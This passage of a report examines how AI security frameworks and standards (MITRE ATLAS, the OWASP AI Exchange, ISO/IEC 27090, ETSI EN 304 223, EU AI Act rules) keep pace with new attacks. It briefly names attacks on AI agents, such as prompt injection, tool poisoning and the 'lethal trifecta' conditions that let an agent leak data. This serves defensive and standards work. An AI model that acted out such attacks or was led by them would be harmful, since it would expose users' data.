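Like NIST's attack numbers, those in ATLAS don't depend on rank, and they stay the same when MITRE renames an entry. For example, technique AML.T0005 is called "Create Proxy ML Model" in *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern*, the copy of ATLAS that CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, added to the threat-sharing platform MISP in 2024. MITRE now calls the technique "Create Proxy AI Model", but a rule with the old tag still leads to the right entry.

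The OpenClaw report's table lists techniques by name, without numbers, including "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application". The July data file has "Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application" instead. A person can guess that these are the same technique, but a program that compares names would not match them.

Technique numbers can also disappear between versions. The May version of ATLAS listed "Publish Poisoned Datasets" as a separate technique, but by July its number was gone, probably because MITRE had folded it into a broader entry on poisoned AI artifacts. Both versions had 101 techniques, so comparing the totals would not reveal the change. When MITRE replaces a technique in ATT&CK, it marks the old entry as revoked and names the new one. For instance, "Default Credentials" now points to "Insecure Credentials: Default Credentials", and software can follow that link automatically.

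Version numbers matter when comparing results. Anthropic mapped 13,873 actions from accounts it had investigated onto version 18 of ATT&CK and found all 14 tactics in use. There have been 15 tactics since Defense Evasion was split, so a later study could report a rise from 14 to 15 even if attackers had changed nothing. Because Anthropic stated which version it used, readers could trace that rise to the split.

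Machine-readable files let programs do much of the checking. MITRE gives the ATLAS file two version numbers, 2026.07 for its content and 6.0.0 for its format. Developers can therefore tell whether an update has new content, which should cause no trouble for programs that read the file, or a new format, which may break them. MITRE also publishes ATLAS in STIX, a common format for exchanging information about threats.

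MITRE publishes human-readable and machine-readable lists of changes to ATT&CK, and sorts changed entries by how much they changed. ATT&CK Sync, a tool from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, also shows the old and new text of each altered field side by side, so a reviewer can ignore an entry in which only a web address changed. MITRE keeps a copy of this tool among its ATLAS repositories.

ATLAS entries have a modification date but no version number of their own. Most techniques in the July file have the same date, 27 May 2026, which suggests a bulk edit. A user therefore can't tell from the date whether a technique's meaning changed, and has to read the change log or compare the files.

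Links to other publishers' guidance also go out of date. On 31 July 2026, MITRE added a mitigation for attacks that run up computing costs and cited OWASP's LLM10:2025. Three days later, OWASP moved that risk to number six in its new edition.

A company can benefit from monthly releases without changing its tools every month. Its analysts can read each release for news, while its tool builders stay on a fixed version and move to a newer one every quarter.

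### Companies that contribute

MITRE relies on companies for much of this material. Cunningham and Dotter credit Secure AI with helping to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, equal to about a quarter of what ATLAS held in July, as well as more than ten mitigations and 20 case studies. The 16 companies they thank include buyers of security products (five banks and a hospital operator) and sellers such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet.

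Such help is useful because researchers who work on agents every day can recognise a new method sooner than a small editorial team that has to follow the whole field. Zenity, which is not among the 16, drew on its own research into how agents fail for its first contribution. It then helped write up SesameOp, a hidden program that received an attacker's commands through an OpenAI service. Microsoft described SesameOp on 3 November 2025, and MITRE's entry is dated 24 December, 51 days later.

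Contributors to ATLAS also have reasons to prefer some subjects. On a page about its contributions, Zenity writes that "framework alignment is becoming a procurement signal" and offers a demonstration of its product. It suggests that buyers ask whether a supplier's detections match ATLAS techniques. A company that helped define those techniques is well placed to pass that test. It may take longer for somebody to write up an attack that no contributor studies or sells protection against.

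Readers can partly check this using the maturity label. Zenity's page presents five techniques from the first update of 2026. By July, ATLAS rated two of them as Realized, two as Demonstrated and one as Feasible, so the company's additions were not all speculative. However, the label doesn't help readers identify what is missing from the catalogue.

MITRE doesn't always add company research quickly either. It added HiddenLayer's work on OpenClaw within days, but took 15 months to add the same company's October 2024 demonstration of an attack on a version of Claude that operates a computer.

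ATT&CK has an advisory council of suppliers and customers, whose members include an adviser from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and a Purdue University professor. Cunningham and Dotter thank companies, but no public agency or university. ATT&CK's release pages also list contributors by name, often with their employers. In the ATLAS file, case studies name the attacker and often whoever reported the attack, but technique entries have no field for who proposed them. Readers therefore can't easily work out how much of the catalogue came from companies that sell defences against these techniques.

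## Two documents edited continuously, the OWASP AI Exchange and Singapore's companion guide

With monthly releases, readers of MITRE's ATLAS wait about two weeks on average for the next version. The editors of a living document can remove that wait by publishing each change as soon as they approve it. Two publishers have promised this for AI security. OWASP's AI Exchange is a large reference work that volunteers edit in public. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore paired a set of guidelines with a more detailed companion guide and promised to keep updating them.

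### How a change reaches the AI Exchange

Rob van der Veer, who works at the Dutch company Software Improvement Group, founded the OWASP AI Exchange in October 2022 as the AI Security and Privacy Guide and renamed it a year later. According to OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter*, the aim was to "drive standards" rather than set one. The charter included plans for numbered releases, 0.9 and 1.0, but the project now promises "continuous updates instead of occasional publications".

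The master copy is in a repository on GitHub, a service that stores files and records every change to them. Anyone with a free account can propose an edit. OWASP's *AI Security References*, one of the Exchange's pages, explains the procedure:

1. The contributor clicks "Edit page", and GitHub makes a personal copy of the text.
2. The contributor changes the copy and sends a pull request, which asks the project to merge the changes into the master copy.
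3. The maintainers review the request.

If reviewers accept a change, software rebuilds the website from the repository. People who want a larger role can apply to become authors, and the project screens them. OWASP bars contributors from promoting commercial products and requires them to say what they used AI for if it helped materially. It sets no deadline for reviews, so an urgent correction may still have to wait for a volunteer.

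GitHub logs each accepted change as a commit, which has its own identifier and shows the old and new wording. One OWASP commit, which replaced a single line of the overview page, has only the description "Update ai_security_overview.md", so a reader can see what changed but not why. MITRE's sorted lists of changes to ATT&CK are easier to use.

The line in that commit was a permalink, an address meant to keep working even if the editors move the section to another page. Every section of the Exchange has one. The commit changed this one from "owaspaiprojects" to "aiatowasp", and between December 2025 and April 2026 the editors also changed the start of every permalink from "goto" to "go". Citations that use the old addresses work only as long as the maintainers redirect them.

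Control names change too. The August 2025 copy has a control called DETECT ODD INPUT, but the April 2026 contents list has ANOMALOUS INPUT HANDLING instead. ATLAS numbers stay the same when names change, but the Exchange uses the control's name in its address. Even a working permalink leads to the current text, so anyone who needs to cite particular wording has to give the commit identifier or keep a dated copy.

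### What the editors have changed

Copies of the Exchange from different dates show how much it has grown.

| Date of copy | Pages | Authors reported | Pages reportedly contributed to the EU standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 141 | Over 70 | 50 |
| December 2025 | – | Over 70 | 50 |
| April 2026 | 321 | Over 70 | 70 |
| October and November 2026 | 383 | Over 170 | 70 |

The first two page counts are not comparable because the August 2025 copy has a different layout. OWASP described that copy as "over 200 pages", although its contents list ends at page 141. The later rise is more reliable. The copy in OWASP's *AI Exchange* (2026), dated 21 April, has 321 pages, and by November OWASP's *AI Exchange* gave a total of 383, about a fifth more.

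The repository's history also shows frequent editing. At the turn of 2025, OWASP (2024) counted 1,182 commits in the project's two repositories, one of which holds only a reading list on privacy. The Exchange had therefore averaged at most about 45 commits a month since October 2022. Many commits are as small as the change of address, so the count is a poor measure of how quickly new attacks are added to the text.

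Comparing the copies' contents is a better test. In August 2025, the OWASP AI Exchange's section on agents was a short list of their properties and general precautions for using them. By December, it had added the "lethal trifecta", a term it credits to the programmer Simon Willison. The term refers to three conditions that together allow an agent to leak sensitive data: an attacker's text can reach the model, the model has access to the data, and it can send data out. The idea is close to the rule of two. In the April 2026 copy, the chapter on attacks against running systems ended at section 4.7. It now has a section 4.9 on isolating agents from other systems, with an example from an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

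Other passages have become outdated. In December 2026, the references page still listed NIST's 2019 draft taxonomy, with no note that NIST had abandoned and replaced it. In October 2026, the roadmap still listed a major update as due "before summer 2026". Without a yearly edition, editors of a living document have no set occasion to reread the whole text, so a page can stay unchanged until somebody notices a problem.

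The number of authors the project reports is a poor guide to how many people do this work. Its list of contributors has 83 names, about half that number. OWASP credits 17 of the 83 with reviewing the draft EU standard in summer 2026, and lists no other contribution for most of those 17. GitHub listed 45 contributors to the repository in February 2026, though people can also contribute by commenting or sending text to an editor.

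### From the Exchange to the standards committees

Van der Veer wanted the Exchange to supply text for formal standards, particularly ISO/IEC 27090 on AI security and the security standard for the EU's AI Act. OWASP gives up copyright in the Exchange, so standards committees can copy from it without asking permission or giving credit.

At first this depended on van der Veer's seat as a Dutch representative in the working group of CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. Some people there did not take OWASP seriously because it was not an official standards organisation. In January 2024 OWASP applied to become a liaison organisation, which can read a working group's documents, contribute text and attend meetings. Van der Veer (2024) told OWASP's board in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary* that the European countries approved the request after six weeks. The fee is about $700 a year per working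 group.

The public record shows the main stages of the contribution to the EU standard:

- **Probably late 2023:** OWASP asks readers for urgent help with input due in mid-December.
- **7 February 2025:** a draft goes to the European Commission and EU countries for consultation after the working group approves it, according to van der Veer (2025), in *OWASP's role in standardization*.
- **7 May 2026:** the draft, prEN 18282, reaches the public enquiry stage. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) gives a due date of 27 August 2025, more than eight months earlier.
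- **15 May to 15 July 2026:** the German standards body, DIN (2026), publishes the draft and collects comments.

The Exchange's text therefore took more than two years to reach a public enquiry. Its editors kept changing the original during that time, so the draft and the website may now differ. Van der Veer also leads work to bring the group's research for the standard back into the Exchange. Readers can then use that research without waiting for the final standard or paying for the draft, which DIN sells for €149.80.

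The standards bodies confirm the relationship, but not how much of the text came from OWASP. ISO lists OWASP as a category C liaison to its working group on security controls, which is for organisations that make technical contributions and participate actively. DIN names the committee responsible for the European draft and credits no outside groups.

OWASP's figure of 70 pages for the EU standard can't describe what is in the draft, because DIN lists the entire document at 57 pages. The volunteers may have submitted 70 pages that the committee then shortened, or counted pages in a different layout. The figure is best read as a measure of their effort. OWASP very likely had some influence, since the EU member states elected Van der Veer co-editor, but the main account of that influence comes from him, and he has an interest in it.

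### Singapore's guidelines and companion guide

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore divided its advice between two voluntary documents. The Guidelines on Securing AI Systems contain principles for each stage of a system's life, from planning onwards. The Companion Guide lists practical measures and controls, drawn from industry and academic work, and refers readers to ATLAS and OWASP's ranked lists. When the agency asked for comments in 2024, Rahmat Lim & Partners' *CSA seeks comments on draft guidelines and companion guide on securing AI*, a law firm's summary, described only the Companion Guide as a living document. The agency's *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* now says both "will be maintained as living resources".

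According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *CSA launches guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* (2024), the agency took comments on the drafts from 31 July to 15 September 2024 and published the first finalised versions on 15 October, 11 weeks after the drafts.

There is much less evidence of editing since then. *Singapore's Cyber Security Agency Releases Comprehensive Guides to Enhance AI System Security* (Werner, 2024), an article with an update from September 2025, reports that the Guidelines were unchanged and implies that the Companion Guide had changed. Later descriptions do not mention a new edition. *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2026), an OECD database entry from May 2026, dates the Guidelines to October 2024. *CSA publishes addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026), from August 2026, still describes both documents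 as published in 2024. The agency takes suggestions by email and publishes PDFs, so outsiders can't check the history line by line as they can on GitHub.

The one clearly documented addition is a separate addendum on AI agents. The agency released a draft on 22 October 2025, and Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* reports that comments closed on 31 December and the final text followed on 17 June 2026. That was almost eight months after the draft and 20 months after the Companion Guide. The agency took five and a half months to publish the final text after comments closed, compared with one month in 2024.

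The addendum contains practical detail that a living guide should be able to absorb, yet the agency published it like an ordinary new document. The timing also seems to have depended partly on events, because the agency launched the 2024 documents and announced the draft addendum at successive Singapore International Cyber Weeks, both in October. The addendum was still finished ahead of NIST's overlay on agents.

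Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the addendum is meant to be read alongside the two earlier documents. Because it is separate, people who cited the 2024 texts do not have to change anything, but someone securing an agent now has three documents to consult. The addendum's status is also somewhat unclear. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) is the page for the final version, but its summary still describes the addendum as released "for public consultation".

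### Auditing against a text that moves

The main objection to living documents is that nobody can be audited against a text that keeps changing. Suppose a supplier promises to follow the AI Exchange and passes a review in March. The editors add a control in April, and in May a customer complains that the supplier lacks it. The two can then dispute whether the contract meant the March text or the current one. Two auditors working in the same month might also read different wording.

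Dated snapshots make clear which version of a text applies. The Exchange offers its contents as a PDF, and because OWASP claims no copyright, a company can attach that PDF to a contract. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* similarly links to a PDF of Singapore's Guidelines dated 15 October 2024. A reader who follows that link can find the version the guide refers to, but may miss anything Singapore has published since.

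The exam institute EXIN bases a 40-question certification exam on the April 2026 snapshot of the Exchange (*Preparation Guide*, 2026). This gives candidates a fixed text to study, and van der Veer, quoted by EXIN (2026), says the expertise is "now testable". By early December that text was more than seven months old and lacked the section on isolating agents. Threat modelling and the risks of agents together account for 5 percent of the marks, or two questions.

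A snapshot thus brings back some of the delay that continuous editing removes. If an auditor adopts an up-to-date copy once a year, the text in use will be six months old on average. That is still better than the nine months calculated earlier for a yearly edition, but the improvement is smaller than the word "living" suggests.

OWASP directs auditors to its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a checklist of requirements that a tester can verify, rather than to the Exchange. The AISVS release policy deals with the objection more fully than a snapshot does. Each requirement has an identifier that includes the version, such as v1.0-C9.4.3 for the third requirement in section 4 of chapter 9. Editors lock each version after release. They can add, remove or change requirements in a minor release, but can rearrange chapters or sections only in a major one. When they begin work on a major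 version, they keep maintaining the old one for an announced period, so companies don't have to rebuild their compliance work at once.

The policy sets no fixed release schedule. Editors add an attack or defence once it is "established enough to specify and test", so the checklist will usually lag behind the Exchange. A company audited against version 1.0 can also ignore a requirement added in version 1.01. A contract could limit this by requiring the newest minor release after a grace period of, say, six months.

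Another answer, based on Singapore's division, is for auditors to hold an organisation to stable principles and treat the changing detail as advice. But principles alone give an auditor little to test. According to the OECD entry, the Guidelines rest on the idea that AI should be "secure by design and secure by default", and two competent auditors could disagree about whether a particular agent meets that description. To settle the matter, they would need the specific controls in the Companion Guide and the addendum, and they would have to agree on the date of the text they were using.

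## European and international standards, their approval stages and their place in law

A formal standard gives auditors a text that, unlike a living document, stays the same until the next edition. Legislators can give it legal effect because its wording is fixed and national standards bodies have voted for it. Producing a standard usually takes about three years, but ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on attacks against AI systems, took just over four.

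### The stages of an international standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write standards for information technology. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, which send experts to committees and vote on drafts. Their rulebook, the Directives, sets out the procedure (ISO/IEC, 2026). A new edition took effect on 5 October 2026, the date ISO (2026) had announced to its committees in May.

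| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating countries vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens the vote |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | No set period |
| Committee | Countries comment until the chair judges that they agree | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and send comments | 12 weeks |
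| Approval | National bodies vote on the final draft | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and issues the standard | 6 weeks |

A committee can also study a new subject for up to 24 months before making a proposal.

The times in the table add up to 44 weeks with one committee draft and the usual voting periods. The rest of a project goes into writing drafts and handling comments, each of which the committee must answer. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2024), the subcommittee for information security, planned a revision of another of its standards with a year between main steps, from a working draft in December 2024 to publication in December 2027. IsecT's *27000 & 27017 updates "soon-as"* (2026), a blog post by a long-time member of that subcommittee, describes about six rounds of comments, each lasting six months or more.

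Under the new rules, the central office cancels any project that does not reach the approval stage within 36 months, unless it grants one extension of up to 12 months.

The cut-off date for new technical content comes before the approval vote. National bodies can accept or reject the final draft, but once they approve it, the committee can't make technical changes and keeps their comments for the next review. The standard therefore omits any attack that becomes known in the months after the cut-off date, however serious.

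Standards remain hard to change after publication. ISO/IEC allows corrections for errors and ambiguities, but not for information that has become outdated. A committee can amend part of a standard, but the amendment goes through the same stages as a new text. Each first edition also has a stability date, at most five years away, and users can expect the text to stay the same until then. The committee can start a revision earlier, or it can confirm the old text for up to 12 more years.

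The Directives also provide for documents that can be published faster. A technical specification, meant for subjects still under development, needs one eight-week vote on the draft. A publicly available specification, meant for urgent needs, requires only a simple majority and expires after six years at most. Committees that expect frequent changes can appoint a maintenance agency or keep the standard as a database. A committee working on a fast-moving subject could therefore avoid some of the delay of a full international standard by choosing a specification instead.

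### ISO/IEC 27090

The project began on 15 September 2022 (ISO/IEC, 2025), almost eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Comments on the committee draft closed on 21 March 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024). The enquiry draft followed in April 2025, and voting on it ended on 10 July (ISO/IEC, 2025). The final draft reached the approval stage on 12 March 2026, and ISO/IEC published the standard on 14 October 2026, 49 months after the project began (ISO/IEC, 2026).

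ISO/IEC 27090 took 66 weeks to go from the end of its successful enquiry vote to publication. The new Directives allow at most 40 weeks for this last part if the committee needs no further draft. The standard also reached the approval stage in its 42nd month, so it would have needed an extension under the new 36-month limit.

The editors had to finish the technical content by March 2026, seven months before publication. If D is seven months and the next edition comes after five years, the formula gives an average age of 37 months. National bodies could last propose changes during the enquiry, which ended 15 months before publication. Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning the month the enquiry draft came out, so national bodies had about three months to notice the attack and suggest adding it.

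A standard that goes through a slow procedure can still include content added after work on it began. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* says the standard covers at least a dozen attacks, including prompt injection, which hardly anyone had heard of in September 2022. Each attack gets about a page on how it works, what it can do, and how to detect and mitigate it. A list of references directs readers to research and more practical advice.

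IsecT criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and insiders. The committee seems to have narrowed the scope on purpose. Its 2024 draft covered "security threats and failures", but "failures" had been changed to "compromises" by the enquiry draft. A faster procedure would not have closed this gap, because it comes from the standard's scope rather than from delay.

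The standard's stated aim is to provide information, which gives an auditor less to test than requirements would. It is also expensive. DIN listed the ISO/IEC (2026) final draft from €233.60, while OWASP's AI Exchange covers many of the same attacks for free.

### From a British code to a European standard

The UK government took a faster route. In May 2024 it asked for comments on a draft code of practice for AI cyber security, and on 31 January 2025 it published the final version, a voluntary code with 13 principles. It planned from the start to offer the text to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, as the basis for a standard.

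ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in two and a half months. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) was complete on 15 April 2025, 18 days before its due date. The specification kept the code's 13 principles and divided them into 72 trackable items across five phases of a system's life (ETSI, 2025). The content changed little, but a recognised standards body now published what had been one government's advice to its own country.

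The next step, a European standard, took eight months. ETSI prepared a draft in September 2025, and comments in Slovenia, one of the countries consulted, closed on 30 November, according to ETSI. The final version, EN 304 223, is dated December 2025. CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes new standard setting baseline cybersecurity requirements* dates the announcement to 15 January 2026.

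The text mainly gained authority in those months. The September draft had 16 pages, one more than the specification. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports that the standard went through extensive review and a formal vote by national standards organisations. National bodies must also adopt a European standard as their own, and Estonia did so on 31 December 2025.

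The European standard was ready about 11 months after the British code, and 19 months after the government began consulting on the code. Even 19 months is well under half the time that ISO/IEC 27090 took. Much of the difference arose because ETSI started with a short, nearly finished text that had already been through a public consultation and drew on earlier work. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to both the code and the secure development guidelines that the British and American cyber security agencies had published. IsecT also names a sound and uncontentious first draft as one of the few shortcuts in standards work, and NIST's zero drafts rely on the same idea.

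The British code's principles are worded to outlast particular attacks. Organisations should regularly review their staff's training on AI threats and update it when substantial new threats emerge. They should also repeat their threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how) when they change a system's settings. Data poisoning and a few other attacks appear as examples, so the instruction remains correct when the examples are old. The code covers any system that incorporates deep neural networks, the technology behind generative AI.

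This wording has the weakness that Trout and colleagues describe in abstract standards. The standard fits 72 items into 15 pages, which leaves little room to explain how to do any of them, and two auditors could disagree about whether a company's threat modelling is good enough. The UK government and ETSI put the practical detail into separate implementation guides, which they can revise without another vote on the standard. An auditor who relies on such a guide is again judging companies by text that national bodies have not approved.

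### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The strictest rules of the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure.

Its fifth paragraph contains the main cybersecurity rule, which requires a high-risk system to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The safeguards must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

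The paragraph doesn't mention prompt injection. An instruction hidden in a web page arguably counts as an input designed to make the model err, and the general duty covers attempts to alter a system's outputs by any method. The general duty will therefore probably stay current longer than the list.

EU product laws usually leave technical detail to standards. Legislators decide what a product must achieve, and experts in the standards bodies work out how to achieve and test it. Technical detail is also easier to change in a standard than in a law. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and amending it requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, while a standards committee can revise its text without their agreement.

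Following the standard remains voluntary, but companies have a strong incentive to do so. Once the European Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A company that chooses another method has to show for itself that it meets them. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI applications, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act.

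The cybersecurity standard for Article 15 is prEN 18282, a CEN and CENELEC draft to which OWASP's volunteers contributed. It follows the law closely. According to iTeh Standards, most of the sections on safeguards each cover one of the five problems, using the same five steps from prevention to control. Threats to generative AI models have only a short section, which begins on page 35 and is followed by the chapter on testing on page 36, while data poisoning gets about two pages.

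The draft makes some allowance for change, with a section on events in a system's life that trigger new tests. It also describes techniques as still developing, and lets a provider use an alternative when a particular technique is not reasonably attainable, if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. A provider could use this exception to adopt a better defence before the next edition or to excuse a weak one, and its assessor would have to judge which it had done.

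### The late standard and the postponed dates

The Commission originally asked for the AI Act's standards by 30 April 2025. According to DIN, the formal project for the cybersecurity standard began on 5 November 2024, less than six months before that deadline. The enquiry opened in May 2026, and iTeh Standards gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. If CEN and CENELEC meet that date, the standard will be published more than 20 months after the original deadline. The Commission must then decide whether to cite it.

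In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional measure to speed up the AI Act standards. European standards normally go through an enquiry and then a formal vote. Under the measure, a standard can be published directly after a positive enquiry, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee will immediately start work on the next version, which will address the comments from the enquiry.

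Skipping the vote saves months but moves the cut-off date back to before the enquiry. If a national body points out a missing attack, the committee will publish the standard without it and consider it for the next version. If prEN 18282 were published on the forecast date, D would be at least eight months. Skipping the vote works well only if the next version follows quickly.

The first standard to enter the enquiry under this measure was for quality management. Countries had 12 weeks to vote and comment on it, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The 2026 list in *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, shows the quality management standard as published and the cybersecurity standard still under development.

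The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, before companies would have had most of the standards. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the date to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports. Companies would then not have had to comply before they knew the details, but the date would have depended on committees that had already missed their deadlines.

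Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old date. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules for stand-alone systems now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* says the postponed dates fall in 2027 or 2028. The later year applies to AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery.

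In early December 2026, Article 15 is law but does not yet apply to high-risk systems, and the standard that would explain how to comply is still a draft. If the standard is published on the forecast date and the Commission cites it immediately, providers of stand-alone systems will have less than 11 months to implement it. Companies can already use EN 304 223, which is final and free to download. However, the Estonian catalogue does not link it to any directive or regulation, so following it does not give a company the presumption of conformity.

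### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

For general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, the AI Act provides a quicker instrument, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies can sign this voluntary code and use it to show that they meet the Act's duties until a harmonised standard is available. Independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office started work at the end of September 2024 and took comments from hundreds of participants on three drafts. They finished on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline but less than ten months after they started.

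The Code's security commitments apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A company that signs must set a security goal stating which kinds of attacker it intends to withstand, including outside groups and insiders, and adopt safeguards that meet it. The Code lists many safeguards, such as encrypting the model's parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model), limiting who can access them and commissioning independent security reviews. A company may replace most of these with others that achieve the same objectives, so it can adopt a new defence without waiting for a new edition of the Code.

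These commitments are mainly meant to stop people from stealing a model or accessing it without authorisation. They are of limited use to a business that wants to protect its own agent from prompt injection.

The Code requires signatories to keep their own documents current. Each one writes a framework describing how it manages safety and security risks. It must assess the framework at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. It must then make any necessary update without undue delay, record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. It must also update a separate report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

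The Commission expects to review the Code itself at least every two years, so the first review should come by summer 2027. This arrangement leaves the quickest updates to the companies, which is useful because they learn about attacks on their own models before a committee does. But each company also writes the framework by which the AI Office will partly judge it, and competitors may set different security goals. The Code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the law.

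### Arguments about the slow procedure

Supporters of the formal procedure argue that a standard is valuable because countries and interest groups have agreed on it. ISO/IEC defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues from any significant group affected. Consensus does not require unanimity, but the committee must try to take everyone's views into account. The procedure also meets the World Trade Organization's principles for international standards, which include openness and impartiality. A document that one company or government wrote quickly would not have the same claim to acceptance abroad.

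Wide participation can also give a say to people who would otherwise have none. Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations that can comment on the AI Act standards, including a consumer body, a network of equality bodies and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Security engineers may not consider how a hiring system's safeguards affect applicants. CEN-CENELEC defended their shortcut partly by saying that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders, and they described the shortcut as temporary.

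Legal certainty is another reason to keep the text of a standard stable. A manufacturer may spend a year redesigning a product and having it assessed, and needs to know that the requirements will not change in that time. ISO/IEC uses stability dates so that users can rely on a document without unforeseen changes.

In IsecT's *AI security standard 27090*, the subcommittee member complains that AI risks and controls change daily while a standard takes at least three years. The member calls the procedure a "sausage machine" and asks why the committee kept such a narrow focus when at least some developments since 2022 were predictable. Trout and colleagues warn that the law can then lock in a slow standard. Under the AI Act, a company could hold a presumption of conformity based on an edition that omits an attack well known to security teams.

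But the same blogger is wary of simply speeding things up. IsecT argues that fewer or shorter rounds of comments could lower the quality of standards and the benefits of everyone using the same ones. IsecT's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives* warns that the new 36-month limit could produce less polished texts. The 24-month limit on preliminary study could lead to fewer innovative standards if a project's aims are still unclear at the start. The 36-month limit could also let a national body that wants a project to fail raise one contentious side issue after another until time runs out and the central office cancels the work.

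These arguments justify some parts of the delay better than others. The argument for participation supports the votes and comment periods, which take up 38 of the 44 weeks in the table. Those 38 weeks are less than a fifth of the 49 months that ISO/IEC 27090 took. Some of the remaining time is necessary, because experts settle their disagreements in the meetings between votes. But openness and legal certainty do not seem to require eight months between the end of the enquiry vote and a final draft, when the new rules allow 16 weeks.

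The case for certainty also depends on what the fixed text contains. A duty to repeat threat modelling after every significant change does little harm when it is five years old, but a list of attacks can mislead people within a year. Both ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282 currently organise much of their advice by type of attack.

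## The April 2026 briefing on AI-found vulnerabilities, written in three days

In April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, SANS and two partners wrote a 30-page briefing for chief information security officers (CISOs) in one weekend. *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* deals mostly with attackers who use AI to find flaws in ordinary software, but it also covers protecting a company's own AI agents.

### From announcement to publication

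Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on Tuesday 7 April. In Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, the model produced 181 working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), while Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two under the same conditions. According to SANS Institute (2026), Mythos also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 40 software suppliers and open-source projects early access to repair their products, but most other organisations had to wait for the patches.

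Three people led the writing: Gadi Evron, chief executive of the security company Knostic, who also advises the Cloud Security Alliance; Rich Mogull, the Alliance's chief analyst; and Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at SANS. In *The Mythos CISO Briefing*, Lee recalls that several groups were preparing separate responses and nobody was coordinating them. Evron asked him to join on Friday afternoon, and they wrote until Sunday night. Knostic dates the paper 12 April, five days after Anthropic's announcement, and SANS announced it on 14 April. MITRE had spent 15 days on its OpenClaw report. The other two publishers were OWASP's generative AI project and [un]prompted, which hosts talks on AI security.

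SANS counts more than 60 named contributors, including Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the security writer Bruce Schneier. It also says more than 250 CISOs reviewed the text. Knostic's post about the Cloud Security Alliance briefing says the CISOs "redlined the document live", meaning they marked changes in a shared copy during the writing.

Neither Knostic nor SANS says how many of the 250 reviewers changed anything in the text. Two comments from each would have given the three lead authors 500 to settle in a weekend, so many reviewers probably read some or all of the text without affecting it much. SANS names 12 of the reviewers' employers, including Google, Netflix and Wells Fargo, and mentions more than 40 others.

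### Eleven actions and their deadlines

The briefing has a register of 13 risks, 10 questions for judging a security programme, talking points for a board meeting, and 11 actions with dates. The table sorts the actions by deadline. Its last column compares each action with what security teams commonly did before AI tools, and is not part of the briefing.

| Finish within | Action | Start | New or established |
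|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | Prepare to install patches continuously | This week | Established, but faster |
| 45 days | Update risk models and reports | This week | Established |
| 45 days | Protect the company's AI agents | This month | New |
| 90 days | List all systems and shut down unneeded ones | This month | Established |
| 6 months | Set up a group to approve new defences faster | This week | Established |
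| 6 months | Harden networks and logins | This month | Established |
| 6 months | Plant decoys that reveal intruders | Next 90 days | Established |
| 12 months | Automate the response to attacks | Next 90 days | Established, but extended |
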